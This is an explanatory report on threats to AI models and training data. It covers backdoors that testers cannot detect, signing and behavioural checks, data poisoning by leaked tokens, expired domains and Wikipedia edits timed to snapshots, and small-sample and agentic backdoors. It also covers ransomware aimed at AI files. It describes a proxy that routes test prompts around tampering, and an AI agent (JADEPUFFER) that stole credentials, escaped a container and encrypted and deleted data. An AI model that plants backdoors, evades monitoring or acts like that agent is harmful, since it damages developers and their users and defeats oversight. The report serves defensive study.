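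No tester can reliably detect the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power, because the tampered networks have almost the same statistical distribution as untampered ones. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m outputs, the gap between the distributions is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a hundredfold compression, the gap is about 0.1, so a tester would have only a small advantage over guessing. The backdoor makes very different inputs look alike to the network, which could help someone evade a detection system, but it can't make the model give whatever answer the attacker wants.

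Attackers are also limited in what they can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and having the weights doesn't provide them. Apart from these limits, planting a backdoor through data depends on access to the training set.

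The theorem is less useful to an intruder than its reputation suggests, because it applies to a dishonest trainer whose customer has never had an honest version of the model. If an intruder edits a finished model, the owner can compare the file with a saved copy. The tampered file may look just like an honestly trained model, but it will differ from that copy.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash makes this comparison easier, because the owner needs only a short fingerprint of the file, not a second copy of the weights. A swapped or edited file fails the check however well the attacker has hidden the new behaviour.

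If a publisher lists a model's hash on the same page as the model, an intruder who takes over the page can replace both so that they still match. A digital signature addresses this by tying the hash to the publisher's key, which the publisher can keep somewhere else.

In model signing, a program computes a hash of each file in a model's folder, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. It writes the hashes into a list, and the publisher signs the list with a private key. The user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key. It should do this before loading the model, in case a file is a malicious pickle.

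Private keys can leak, so Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived ones. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs with it. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so a company can look for signatures that somebody else made in its name.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a model-signing tool that Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and HiddenLayer had worked on. Nvidia has signed the models in its catalogue since March 2025. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual changes to a repository but does not require them to.

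A valid signature proves only that the holder of a key or account signed those files. Mithril could have validly signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and users would still have had to notice the missing "h". If an intruder changes the model before the company signs it, the signature covers the altered version. An intruder who controls the publishing process can also get a genuine certificate, as happened with the packages behind Mistral's contaminated kits.

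Signatures also don't show which model a remote server is running. During those 53 hours, Prime Intellect's customers could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights and found that every hash matched, without detecting the swap. The company could have caught it by having its machines verify weights when loading them, unless the intruder used the administrative access to turn off the check.

### Behavioural tests

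Someone who can only send requests has to judge the model by its answers. For a swap like the one at Prime Intellect, a very small test is enough. Suppose that the genuine model refuses 80% of a set of harmful requests. If the tester picks five at random, the chance that it answers all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Five answers in a row are therefore strong evidence of a change. The genuine DeepSeek model refused 82.5% of HarmBench, so the figure for that set is even lower, about 0.016%. The altered copy refused nothing there and would have failed on the first attempt.

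A test that runs every hour needs a second step, because a 0.00032 chance of a false alarm on each test produces nearly three false alarms over a year's 8,760 tests. The tester can respond to each alarm with five more requests, and the genuine model would answer all ten only about once in ten million attempts. An hourly test would probably have revealed the swap within an hour.

Smaller changes take more requests to detect. If an altered model refused 60% of the requests instead of 80%, it would answer five in a row only about 1% of the time, and the tester would need several dozen requests to distinguish it reliably from the genuine model. The genuine model's refusal rate may also change without any tampering, for example because of a new chat template or a more compressed copy of the weights, so the tester has to repeat the baseline measurement after each legitimate update.

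Testers can also compare a model's answers with those of a trusted copy, without looking for any particular fault. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers per prompt from a commercial service and from a reference copy of the same model, then used a statistical test to judge whether both sets could have come from the same source. They found that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Compression or faulty settings can also cause such differences, so they are a reason to investigate but don't prove an attack. Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model because they can't get a trusted copy.

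A behavioural test can find only behaviour that its prompts bring out. PoisonGPT would have passed refusal tests, and no realistic number of ordinary prompts would set off a backdoor triggered by a secret signature. The refusal test worked well in the DeepSeek example partly because the intruder made no effort to hide. An intruder who controls a proxy in front of the model can read each request first, and could send well-known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the altered one. HarmBench and the other two sets are public, so their questions are easy to recognise. A tester can make this harder by writing new questions, mixing them with ordinary requests, and sending them from accounts that look like any other customer's.

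## How can a training data repository be poisoned?

An attacker can poison a developer's training data by breaking into the repository that holds it, usually with a stolen token, and changing the files. The attacker can also put bad material on public web pages that the developer will collect. In both cases the tampering happens before training, so the developer has no clean copy of the weights to compare with the bad ones, and the finished file has a genuine hash and signature.

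### Leaked Hugging Face tokens

In November 2023, the security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the format of Hugging Face access tokens, which developers had left in their programs (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). It asked Hugging Face's own service which account each string belonged to, and 1,681 of the tokens worked. These gave Lasso access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware.

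Of these tokens, 655 let the holder change files as well as read them, and 77 of those allowed changes to an organisation's repositories. Lasso had full control of the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, three families of open models with millions of downloads. Lasso proved this by creating a repository called "test" under Meta's name. It also had write access to 14 datasets that people downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. An attacker with the same tokens could have added records to those datasets, and everyone who then downloaded the newest version would have received them.

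Lasso told the owners and Hugging Face. Many organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens and removed them from the public code the same day. Hugging Face also closed a related gap that had let Lasso use an officially retired type of organisation token to download a private Microsoft model. Lanyado does not report whether anyone else had found the tokens first, which only Hugging Face's logs could show.

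Developers have kept leaking tokens. GitGuardian (2026), a company that scans public code for secrets, reported in March that leaked secrets had grown about 1.6 times as fast as the number of active developers since 2021. It counted more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub in 2025, about as many as in 2024. This count can't be compared with Lasso's, which included only tokens that still worked. Old leaks can still be dangerous. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research by Meli and colleagues, who found that many secrets in public code remained valid long after their owners had published them.

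Some developers leak secrets even when they follow a platform's instructions for storing them. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms and found thousands that leaked credentials. They flagged 936 whose developers had stored secrets as the platform recommends, but whose public activity logs appeared to contain them. They checked a sample by hand and found that many of the leaks were real.

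### Expired domains

An attacker can poison a dataset without a token by buying expired domains. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, with a caption for each image, because the images would be expensive to store and awkward to republish under copyright law. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was published.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to work out how much of the data an attacker could take over. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. In PubFig, a much older set of celebrity photographs, 6.48% were. COYO-700M already had images on expired domains when it was released in August 2022, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses.

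An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each, logged the requests and answered every one with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

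They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Because this attack can replace an image but not its caption, they chose images whose captions already suited the purpose, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model mistake a chosen picture for a chosen object in 60% of trials. Replacing the same number made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

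The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. In a dataset of 3 million images for which they had the originals, a single domain had changed hands and returned different images. The new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

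Wikipedia is harder to poison because volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But AI developers usually train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the site published twice a month. If a page contains a bad edit when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the page five minutes later.

The program that made snapshots of Wikipedia took nearly a day to copy the English edition and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use the previous snapshot to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. With this prediction, an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, leaving volunteers little time to undo the change. Using 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that an attacker who chose the best moment could get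 bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, and it reached 25.3% in one.

The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to vandalise hundreds of thousands of articles in one day. But an attacker needs to alter far fewer.

### Which fixes publishers adopted

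For lists of addresses, Carlini and colleagues proposed the hash check that NIST also recommends. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now include hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

The fix discards a lot of data. When the researchers downloaded the 3-million-image set again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website shrinking its pictures. A developer who checks hashes strictly would lose more than 60% of the surviving images, so there is a strong temptation to leave the option off. Three large datasets released after the paper had no hashes at all.

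The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that the delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change in Wikimedia's procedure.

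Neither fix works for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers of language models use, because the web as a whole has no trusted original to hash and no editors to correct it.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of those tokens, the share used in one earlier experiment, they would need roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

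In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data hardly mattered (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

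Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* gives the trigger as the word "sudo". The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. With 100 documents, the attack failed. A likely reason the number needed stayed constant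 is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, so a supplier such as Mercor would be a plausible place to plant poisoned examples, although the thieves in the Mercor breach are known only to have copied data.

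Souly and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, because it is easy to measure, and a more useful backdoor might need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The largest models they tested had 13 billion weights, and they put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves.

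### Harmful actions need more poison

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up two of these open questions. They wanted a poisoned model to do real damage as an agent by responding to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean data.

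One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without further effort from the attacker. The table shows how often an agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
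|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. On standard tests, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones, and they almost never issued the command without the trigger. Larger models were more vulnerable at every stage. Hu and colleagues expect the same of commercial models, which are far larger, but could not afford to test this.

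The wording of the poison also mattered. Some documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. At the largest size, with the file path as trigger, the imitated conversations succeeded 3.2% of the time and the plain statements 92.7%. The plain statements are also harder for a filter to recognise.

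But 0.1% of this training set was about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-weight model issued the command on 1.4% of requests containing the rare string, in a single training run. They did not try such small amounts with the file path, which was a far more effective trigger. So a few hundred documents are enough to make a model misbehave in a simple way, but nobody has yet shown that so few can make it reliably attack its user.

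### The odds of finding planted documents

Suppose that a developer checks a random sample of the training data by hand. If the sample contains a fraction f of all documents and the attacker has planted k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a developer checks a random 0.1% of the documents in a repository and 250 of them are planted, the chance that the sample includes at least one planted document is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%.

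The sample would also be very large. At 1,000 tokens a document, the 13-billion-weight model's training set has 260 million documents, so a 0.1% sample has 260,000. One person spending a minute on each would need more than two working years. A 1% sample would raise the chance to 92% but take more than 20 years. Even then, the reader would have to recognise the document as poison, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with a plausible technical note.

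Automatic filters can process every document, but they mostly check form. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested them on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that supplies website owners with faulty text and code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. The researchers judged that 66.5% of the code samples contained errors such as broken logic or misused functions. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a published set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Language models were not a good substitute for human readers either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, six models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human judgements, compared with 0.92 among the human readers.

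### Versions, access logs and provenance

Developers can improve these odds by storing their data in a versioned repository, which keeps the old files whenever someone changes them and gives each state of the dataset its own identifier. If an intruder adds 250 documents, a comparison with the previous version lists all of them, whereas the random sample would probably have found none. This works best for datasets that seldom change. If a monthly update adds millions of legitimate pages, the planted ones are as hard to find as before.

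The developer should also record which version each training run used. After a breach, this record shows which models were trained on the altered data and which checkpoints predate the tampering. People who download public datasets can request a fixed version instead of the newest one, which would have protected them from a later change made with one of Lasso's tokens. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to rewrite the history, so the developer has to keep a copy of the version identifiers where the intruder can't reach it.

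Access logs show which account made a change, and when. If the intruder used a stolen token, the log shows the token's owner, and investigators have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address. Giving each program its own token makes this much easier, because any change made with a token that normally only reads data is suspicious.

Neither record helps if the poison arrived from the web, because the developer's own crawler made the change. The developer also needs provenance records, which show where each document came from, when the crawler fetched it, and what processing it went through. These mainly help a reviewer who has found one bad page to find and remove everything else from the same source. If a domain changed owners in March, the developer can drop the pages fetched after March and keep the older ones.

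A defender can stop an attack by removing only some of the planted documents. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, removing 150 of the 250 would have left 100, too few to have an effect. An attacker can respond by planting more documents or by putting each one on a different, unrelated site. Hu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to anonymous web text, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because no developer can guarantee clean data.

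### Has anyone poisoned a real model?

As of 5 December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case in which an intruder broke into a training data repository and changed the data, altering a model that people used. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the owner of a backdoored model may have no reason to check it for tampering.

Several intruders and researchers have had the access needed to poison training data. Lasso could have changed 14 datasets but did not. Hugging Face found no sign that OpenAI's agents changed any public models or datasets during the July 2026 intrusion. In the closest known case, an intern whom ByteDance dismissed in 2024 sabotaged a model's training. However, the intern was an insider, and public accounts describe interference with the training process but don't show that any data was poisoned.

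The evidence is better for attacks through public sources. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the clearest case because its behaviour changed publicly. However, Tay learned directly from its users, so it would be a poor guide to models trained on a fixed collection of text.

Poisoned pages have also reached the archives that developers train on. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of tools built to frustrate AI crawlers and found 564 different documents from the first half of 2026. Most came from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages, and 14 came from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three sources of these documents, so none came from ordinary websites using the tools. One Nepenthes page from 2025 had also made it into FineWeb, a popular filtered dataset. The researchers checked the archived pages themselves, so it is well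 established that the material got in. They did not show that it changed any model, and 14 faulty documents without a common trigger would be unlikely to do so.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite its websites. But many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can cite sites that were never in their training data. To show poisoning, researchers would have to get the network's claims from a model with web search turned off, then trace them to the network's pages in the training data. Outsiders can't trace them for most commercial models, because the developers don't publish their training data.

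## What happens when models and training data are held to ransom?

Unlike an intruder who poisons training data and hopes the developer never finds out, criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim what they have done, usually in a note with a price or a contact address. They may use ransomware, which locks the victim's files, or data extortion, which is the threat to publish or sell stolen copies. Some gangs do both to the same victim.

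Encrypting files that a developer needs, such as a model, can leave it without a usable copy unless it has a good backup. If the files are only stolen, the developer can keep working with its own copies, but a backup does nothing about the thief's copy.

### Why victims cannot unlock the files themselves

Most ransomware uses hybrid encryption, which combines two methods. The first uses a single key to lock and unlock files, and is fast enough for very large ones. The second uses a pair of keys, and only the private key can unlock what the public key locks. The criminals keep the private key and put the public key in their program. On the victim's machine, the program generates a random key, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the public key and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. The victim can't guess the random key, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values,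 and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Capturing the program doesn't help either, since it contains only the public key. Victims can sometimes recover their files because the programmer made a mistake or because the random key is still in the machine's memory.

### Codefinger and locked cloud storage

Criminals can also lock files without putting any malware on the victim's machines. In January 2025 the security company Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, described an attacker it called Codefinger that targeted storage areas, known as buckets, on Amazon's S3 service. Developers usually keep training data in this kind of storage because it is cheap and many machines can read from it at once.

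Amazon let customers supply their own encryption key with each file. Amazon encrypted the file and then discarded the key, so it could not read the data later. Codefinger used stolen account keys to log in as the customer, then had Amazon re-encrypt the customer's files with a key that only Codefinger knew. Amazon's logs kept a fingerprint of the key, which can be used to check a key but not to reconstruct it. Codefinger also scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left a ransom note in each affected folder.

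This attack exploited no flaw in Amazon's software and put no malware on the victim's own computers for security programs to detect. The attacker needed only a key with permission to read and write files, which many training programs hold. Halcyon knew of two victims, both software developers, and did not report that either had lost AI data. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would switch off this kind of encryption by default for new buckets from April 2026. Customers can turn it back on, but so can an intruder with enough rights over the bucket.

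### JADEPUFFER's first attack

Criminals have also broken in through AI tools. In June 2026 Sysdig recorded an attack that began on an internet-facing server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. In older versions of Langflow, a stranger could use the function that checked users' code to run their own program without logging in. Langflow's developers had fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0, and in May 2025 the US government had listed it among the flaws that attackers were already using.

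Michael Clark, who runs threat research at Sysdig, attributes the attack to an AI agent in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), which is also Sysdig's name for the operation. The agent searched the server for secrets, including keys to AI services and cloud accounts, and copied the database in which Langflow stored its users' credentials. It also opened a file store that still had its default password and held backups and machine-learning files.

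The agent then used the Langflow server to attack its real target, a separate production server with a customer database and a store of configuration settings. It logged in with an administrator's password, and Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

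Paying would not have helped the victim, because the program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. With hybrid encryption, the program would have left an encrypted copy of the key that the criminals could decrypt.

The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, so a language model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and Clark can't tell whether the operator controls it. A victim who paid might have sent the money to someone unconnected with the attack, and the key no longer existed.

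### Was JADEPUFFER an AI agent?

Clark gives several reasons for thinking that a language model ran the attack. The code was full of plain-English comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. Thirty-one seconds after one login failed, the attacker had found the cause and sent a 15-line correction. The attacker also issued more than 600 different, purposeful pieces of code in quick succession, and responded to text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

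I find this convincing evidence that a model wrote the code and chose most of the steps, but not that nobody was in charge. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that Clark told reporters a person had set up the supporting servers and picked the victim. The administrator's password may have come from an earlier break-in by the same person.

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks the person behind the attack was an amateur, citing the lost key and the doubtful payment address. This fits with Clark's view that running an extortion operation now takes little skill. An unskilled operator with a capable agent may well be worse for the victim than a professional gang, which needs a reputation for handing over working keys.

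Sysdig sells software that detects attacks like this one and writes its research for its customers, which is a reason to be careful with its more dramatic conclusions. However, its reports include timestamps and captured code that other specialists can examine.

### ENCFORGE, ransomware with AI files on its list

Within about two weeks, JADEPUFFER had returned to the same Langflow server with a proper ransomware program. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, calls it ENCFORGE and says that somebody built it specifically for AI systems. It looks for about 180 types of file, including:

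- model weights and checkpoints, in PyTorch, safetensors, pickle and several other formats
- vector indexes, which let a program find documents with a similar meaning to a question
- training datasets in the table formats that developers commonly use for large collections

ENCFORGE uses hybrid encryption, so its operator could sell a working key. It encrypts only parts of each file, a common ransomware shortcut that matters more when a single model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Before starting, it shuts down programs that are using the files. The ransom note gives the victim seven days to make contact before the operator deletes the key. Hybrid encryption suits someone who wants to be able to return the files, although Clark describes the program as "built to destroy AI models". This operator may not return them, since the note has the same contact address as the one in June, when nobody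 kept the key.

The claim that ENCFORGE was made for AI systems is partly right. Clark names 22 AI and data formats, about an eighth of the list, and does not publish the rest in full. The others he mentions include Apple office documents and stored passwords. The program also contains Windows code that shuts down Word and Outlook and deletes Windows' own recovery copies, as ransomware for ordinary offices does. The best evidence of an interest in AI is the built-in help text, which explains how to add more file types and uses LoRA adapters, small files that adapt a large model to a particular task, as its example. An author who had just copied a long list of file types would have had no reason to pick that example. I think ENCFORGE is general ransomware whose author deliberately extended it to AI files.

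Langflow was running in a container, which normally isolates a program from the rest of the machine. However, this container could send commands to Docker, the software that creates and controls containers. That access gives full control of the machine. The agent first tried to download ENCFORGE into the container, but the download failed. Over the next five and a half minutes it wrote six scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before, until it could start a second container with access to the machine's whole disk. From there it ordered a trial run of ENCFORGE and then a live run.

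It is less certain that ENCFORGE encrypted anything. The last script counted the locked files, but Sysdig has not published the count, according to The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026). Clark also reports that the program never arrived in the container, yet he then says the scripts copied it from there onto the host. Perhaps a later download worked. Sysdig's sample came from the attacker's server, so its analysis of the program doesn't depend on whether the program reached the container.

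### The Langflow server was probably a decoy

No organisation is known to have lost a model to ENCFORGE, and the server in this attack was probably a decoy. Security companies run decoys, called honeypots, to attract intruders and record what they do. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a group of honeypots that the company set up in March 2026, with vulnerable copies of Langflow, to watch attackers exploit a newer flaw in the same program. The first attempt came within 20 hours of the flaw's publication.

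The JADEPUFFER server seems to have been a decoy, though Clark doesn't call it one. He writes of "planted" text, a file that the agent saved inside a "jail" (a confined area) and "captured" artifacts. Sysdig could record every command, and the server was still running the old version of Langflow when the agent came back after Sysdig had published its first report. A real owner whom Sysdig had warned would probably have updated the software or disconnected the machine. If it was a decoy, any models that ENCFORGE locked there were bait.

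The database server in the first attack is different because somebody probably did lose data. Clark describes it as a victim's production server and blacks out names that would identify the owner. The reported losses are configuration settings and databases, with no mention of models.

The evidence for ENCFORGE consists of one program, one observed session and one operator. The Hacker News found no other victims in Sysdig's account. In early July, before ENCFORGE appeared, Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had seen no operations against others. This shows that someone has written ransomware to target AI files, but not how many developers have encountered it.

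Clark recommends upgrading Langflow to version 1.3.0 or later, but The Hacker News recommends at least 1.9.1, because the US government has since added two more Langflow flaws to its list of flaws under attack.

### Can a developer restore an encrypted model?

An encrypted AI model can be restored from a backup like any other file. Copying the weights back produces exactly the same model, with no retraining. Clark's claim that encrypted models "cannot be restored", unlike the usual targets of ransomware, is therefore wrong as a general statement. He accepts this later in the same article, where he says a backup returns the company to the state it was in when it made the copy, and recommends keeping copies that an intruder can't change.

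His claim holds for a developer with no backup, and AI teams might have none for practical reasons. The files are large, and researchers produce new checkpoints all the time. Many backup systems save space by storing only what has changed since the last copy, but every step of training changes nearly all the weights, so each copy of a model takes up its full size. Teams may also think of a checkpoint as temporary until it becomes the model that customers use.

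For those who have to start again, Clark estimates a cost of $75,000 to $500,000 per model in computing and engineers' time. This applies to a typical company model that someone has adapted from an existing one. It would be far too low for a leading developer's model. Suppose that a company keeps ten such models on one shared disk and loses them all:

10 × $75,000 = $750,000

10 × $500,000 = $5,000,000

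A recent backup cuts this to the cost of the work done since then. The table is based on the assumption that each model took 20 weeks to develop, with spending spread evenly.

| Age of the last usable backup | Share of the work lost | Cost for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 100% | $750,000–$5 million |
| 10 weeks | 50% | $375,000–$2.5 million |
| 4 weeks | 20% | $150,000–$1 million |
| 1 week | 5% | $37,500–$250,000 |

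These figures could be too high or too low. Clark doesn't publish the number of training runs or the salaries behind his estimate, but he says that a single run is fairly cheap and that repeated experiments and engineers' work make up most of the cost. A team that still has its code and its records of what worked can skip many of those experiments the second time. Ten variants of one model may also share a dataset that the team has to prepare only once. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out business lost while the models are unavailable.

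Recovery depends most on whether the training data survived. If it was on the same disk as the model, the company has to reconstruct it before retraining can start. It can collect most public web text again, though some pages will have changed or disappeared. It would have to pay again for any answers it had paid doctors to write, and it cannot repeat last year's customer conversations. Vector indexes are the easiest loss to repair, because a program can rebuild them as long as the documents survive. The public model that the company started from is also easy to replace, since it can usually be downloaded again.

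Weekly backups cost little compared with these sums. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so one copy of all ten models is 1.4 terabytes. Eight weekly copies come to 11.2 terabytes, which costs about $280 a month at $25 a terabyte, roughly the list price of ordinary cloud storage. To resume an interrupted training run, a developer also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight to guide the next adjustment, and a checkpoint that includes them can be several times as large.

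### Backups that an intruder cannot change

Ransomware gangs look for backups first, because a victim who can restore the files has little reason to pay for a key. A copy on the same machine, or one that the same account can delete, may be gone by the time the victim needs it. Sysdig recommends offline or immutable copies.

An offline copy is on a drive or tape that is disconnected from the network except while someone is writing to it. An immutable copy can stay online, but the storage system blocks every request to change or delete it before a set date. In the strictest versions, even the customer's administrator can't shorten that period. Codefinger's stolen keys would not have been enough to erase such a copy.

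Ordinary versioning gives weaker protection. Re-encrypting a file leaves the old, readable version in place, but an intruder whose stolen key allows them to delete old versions can remove it or set a rule that deletes it after a few days.

Immutable backups also preserve any damage already in the data. If the backup program runs after the attack, it saves the encrypted files, and if an intruder poisoned the training data in March, every copy since March is poisoned. The developer needs a copy from before the break-in. That may mean going back months, since the group that robbed the drug maker Novo Nordisk claims to have spent more than two months in its network. A company that keeps only four weekly copies could find that all of them date from after the break-in. To limit storage costs, it can keep just a few older copies, for example one a month for a year.

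Backups also give thieves more copies of the weights to steal, often on systems with less protection than the machines in daily use. Developers can encrypt the backups and keep the key somewhere else, but they then have to look after the key as carefully as the models, because losing it would lock them out of their own backups, as ransomware does.

Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said in SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload* that companies should be able to recover the whole chain, including evaluation data, model registries and records of where models came from. These records are small, and without them a company can restore ten checkpoints and not know which one its customers were using.

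### Novo Nordisk, June 2026

Backups can't stop attackers from leaking or misusing stolen files. On 11 June 2026, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that intruders had accessed a limited number of its internal systems and copied non-public data, including personal data. The Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy had taken some systems offline as a precaution, but its main operations continued. The company did not mention a ransom or any AI models in its statement.

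Most other details come from FulcrumSec, an extortion group that appeared in October 2025. It says it stole more than a terabyte of data, demanded $25 million and began looking for private buyers when the company refused to pay. Insurance Journal carried this account from Reuters, which could not immediately verify the data. The group had given the blog DataBreaches.net a list of more than 700,000 files and what it described as its correspondence with the company from 1 June onwards. The group says the stolen data included source code, drug research, patient data and information about internal AI models.

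FulcrumSec later released a second batch of files, which it says contains 30 AI models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images of cells. Paubox, an email security company, cites a GovInfo Security report and describes the release as Novo Nordisk's AI systems, including models and datasets hosted through Hugging Face. Novo Nordisk has not publicly confirmed that any models were among the stolen data.

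Thomas Willkan, who has followed FulcrumSec for the security company Lab-1, told Reuters that the group's claims are usually genuine. Novo Nordisk has also confirmed that someone copied data, which makes the group's story more plausible. But the "30 AI models" may include copies of public models, which companies often keep beside their own, and the count doesn't show how many Novo Nordisk had trained or adapted. The cell images may be worth more than the models. Researchers stain cells with dyes and photograph them to see what a drug does, and a competitor would have to repeat the laboratory experiments to get the same pictures.

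FulcrumSec says that Chinese buyers showed "a good deal of interest" but that it published the files so that no single laboratory could buy an advantage for "a few million dollars". It is just as likely that nobody made a serious offer. By the group's own account, the data was worth several times more to its owner than to anyone else, which is why extortionists go to the victim first. When the victim refuses, the group can still use the files to frighten the next victim, and publishing them for free does that well. The sellers of Mistral's code had also threatened to release it for free.

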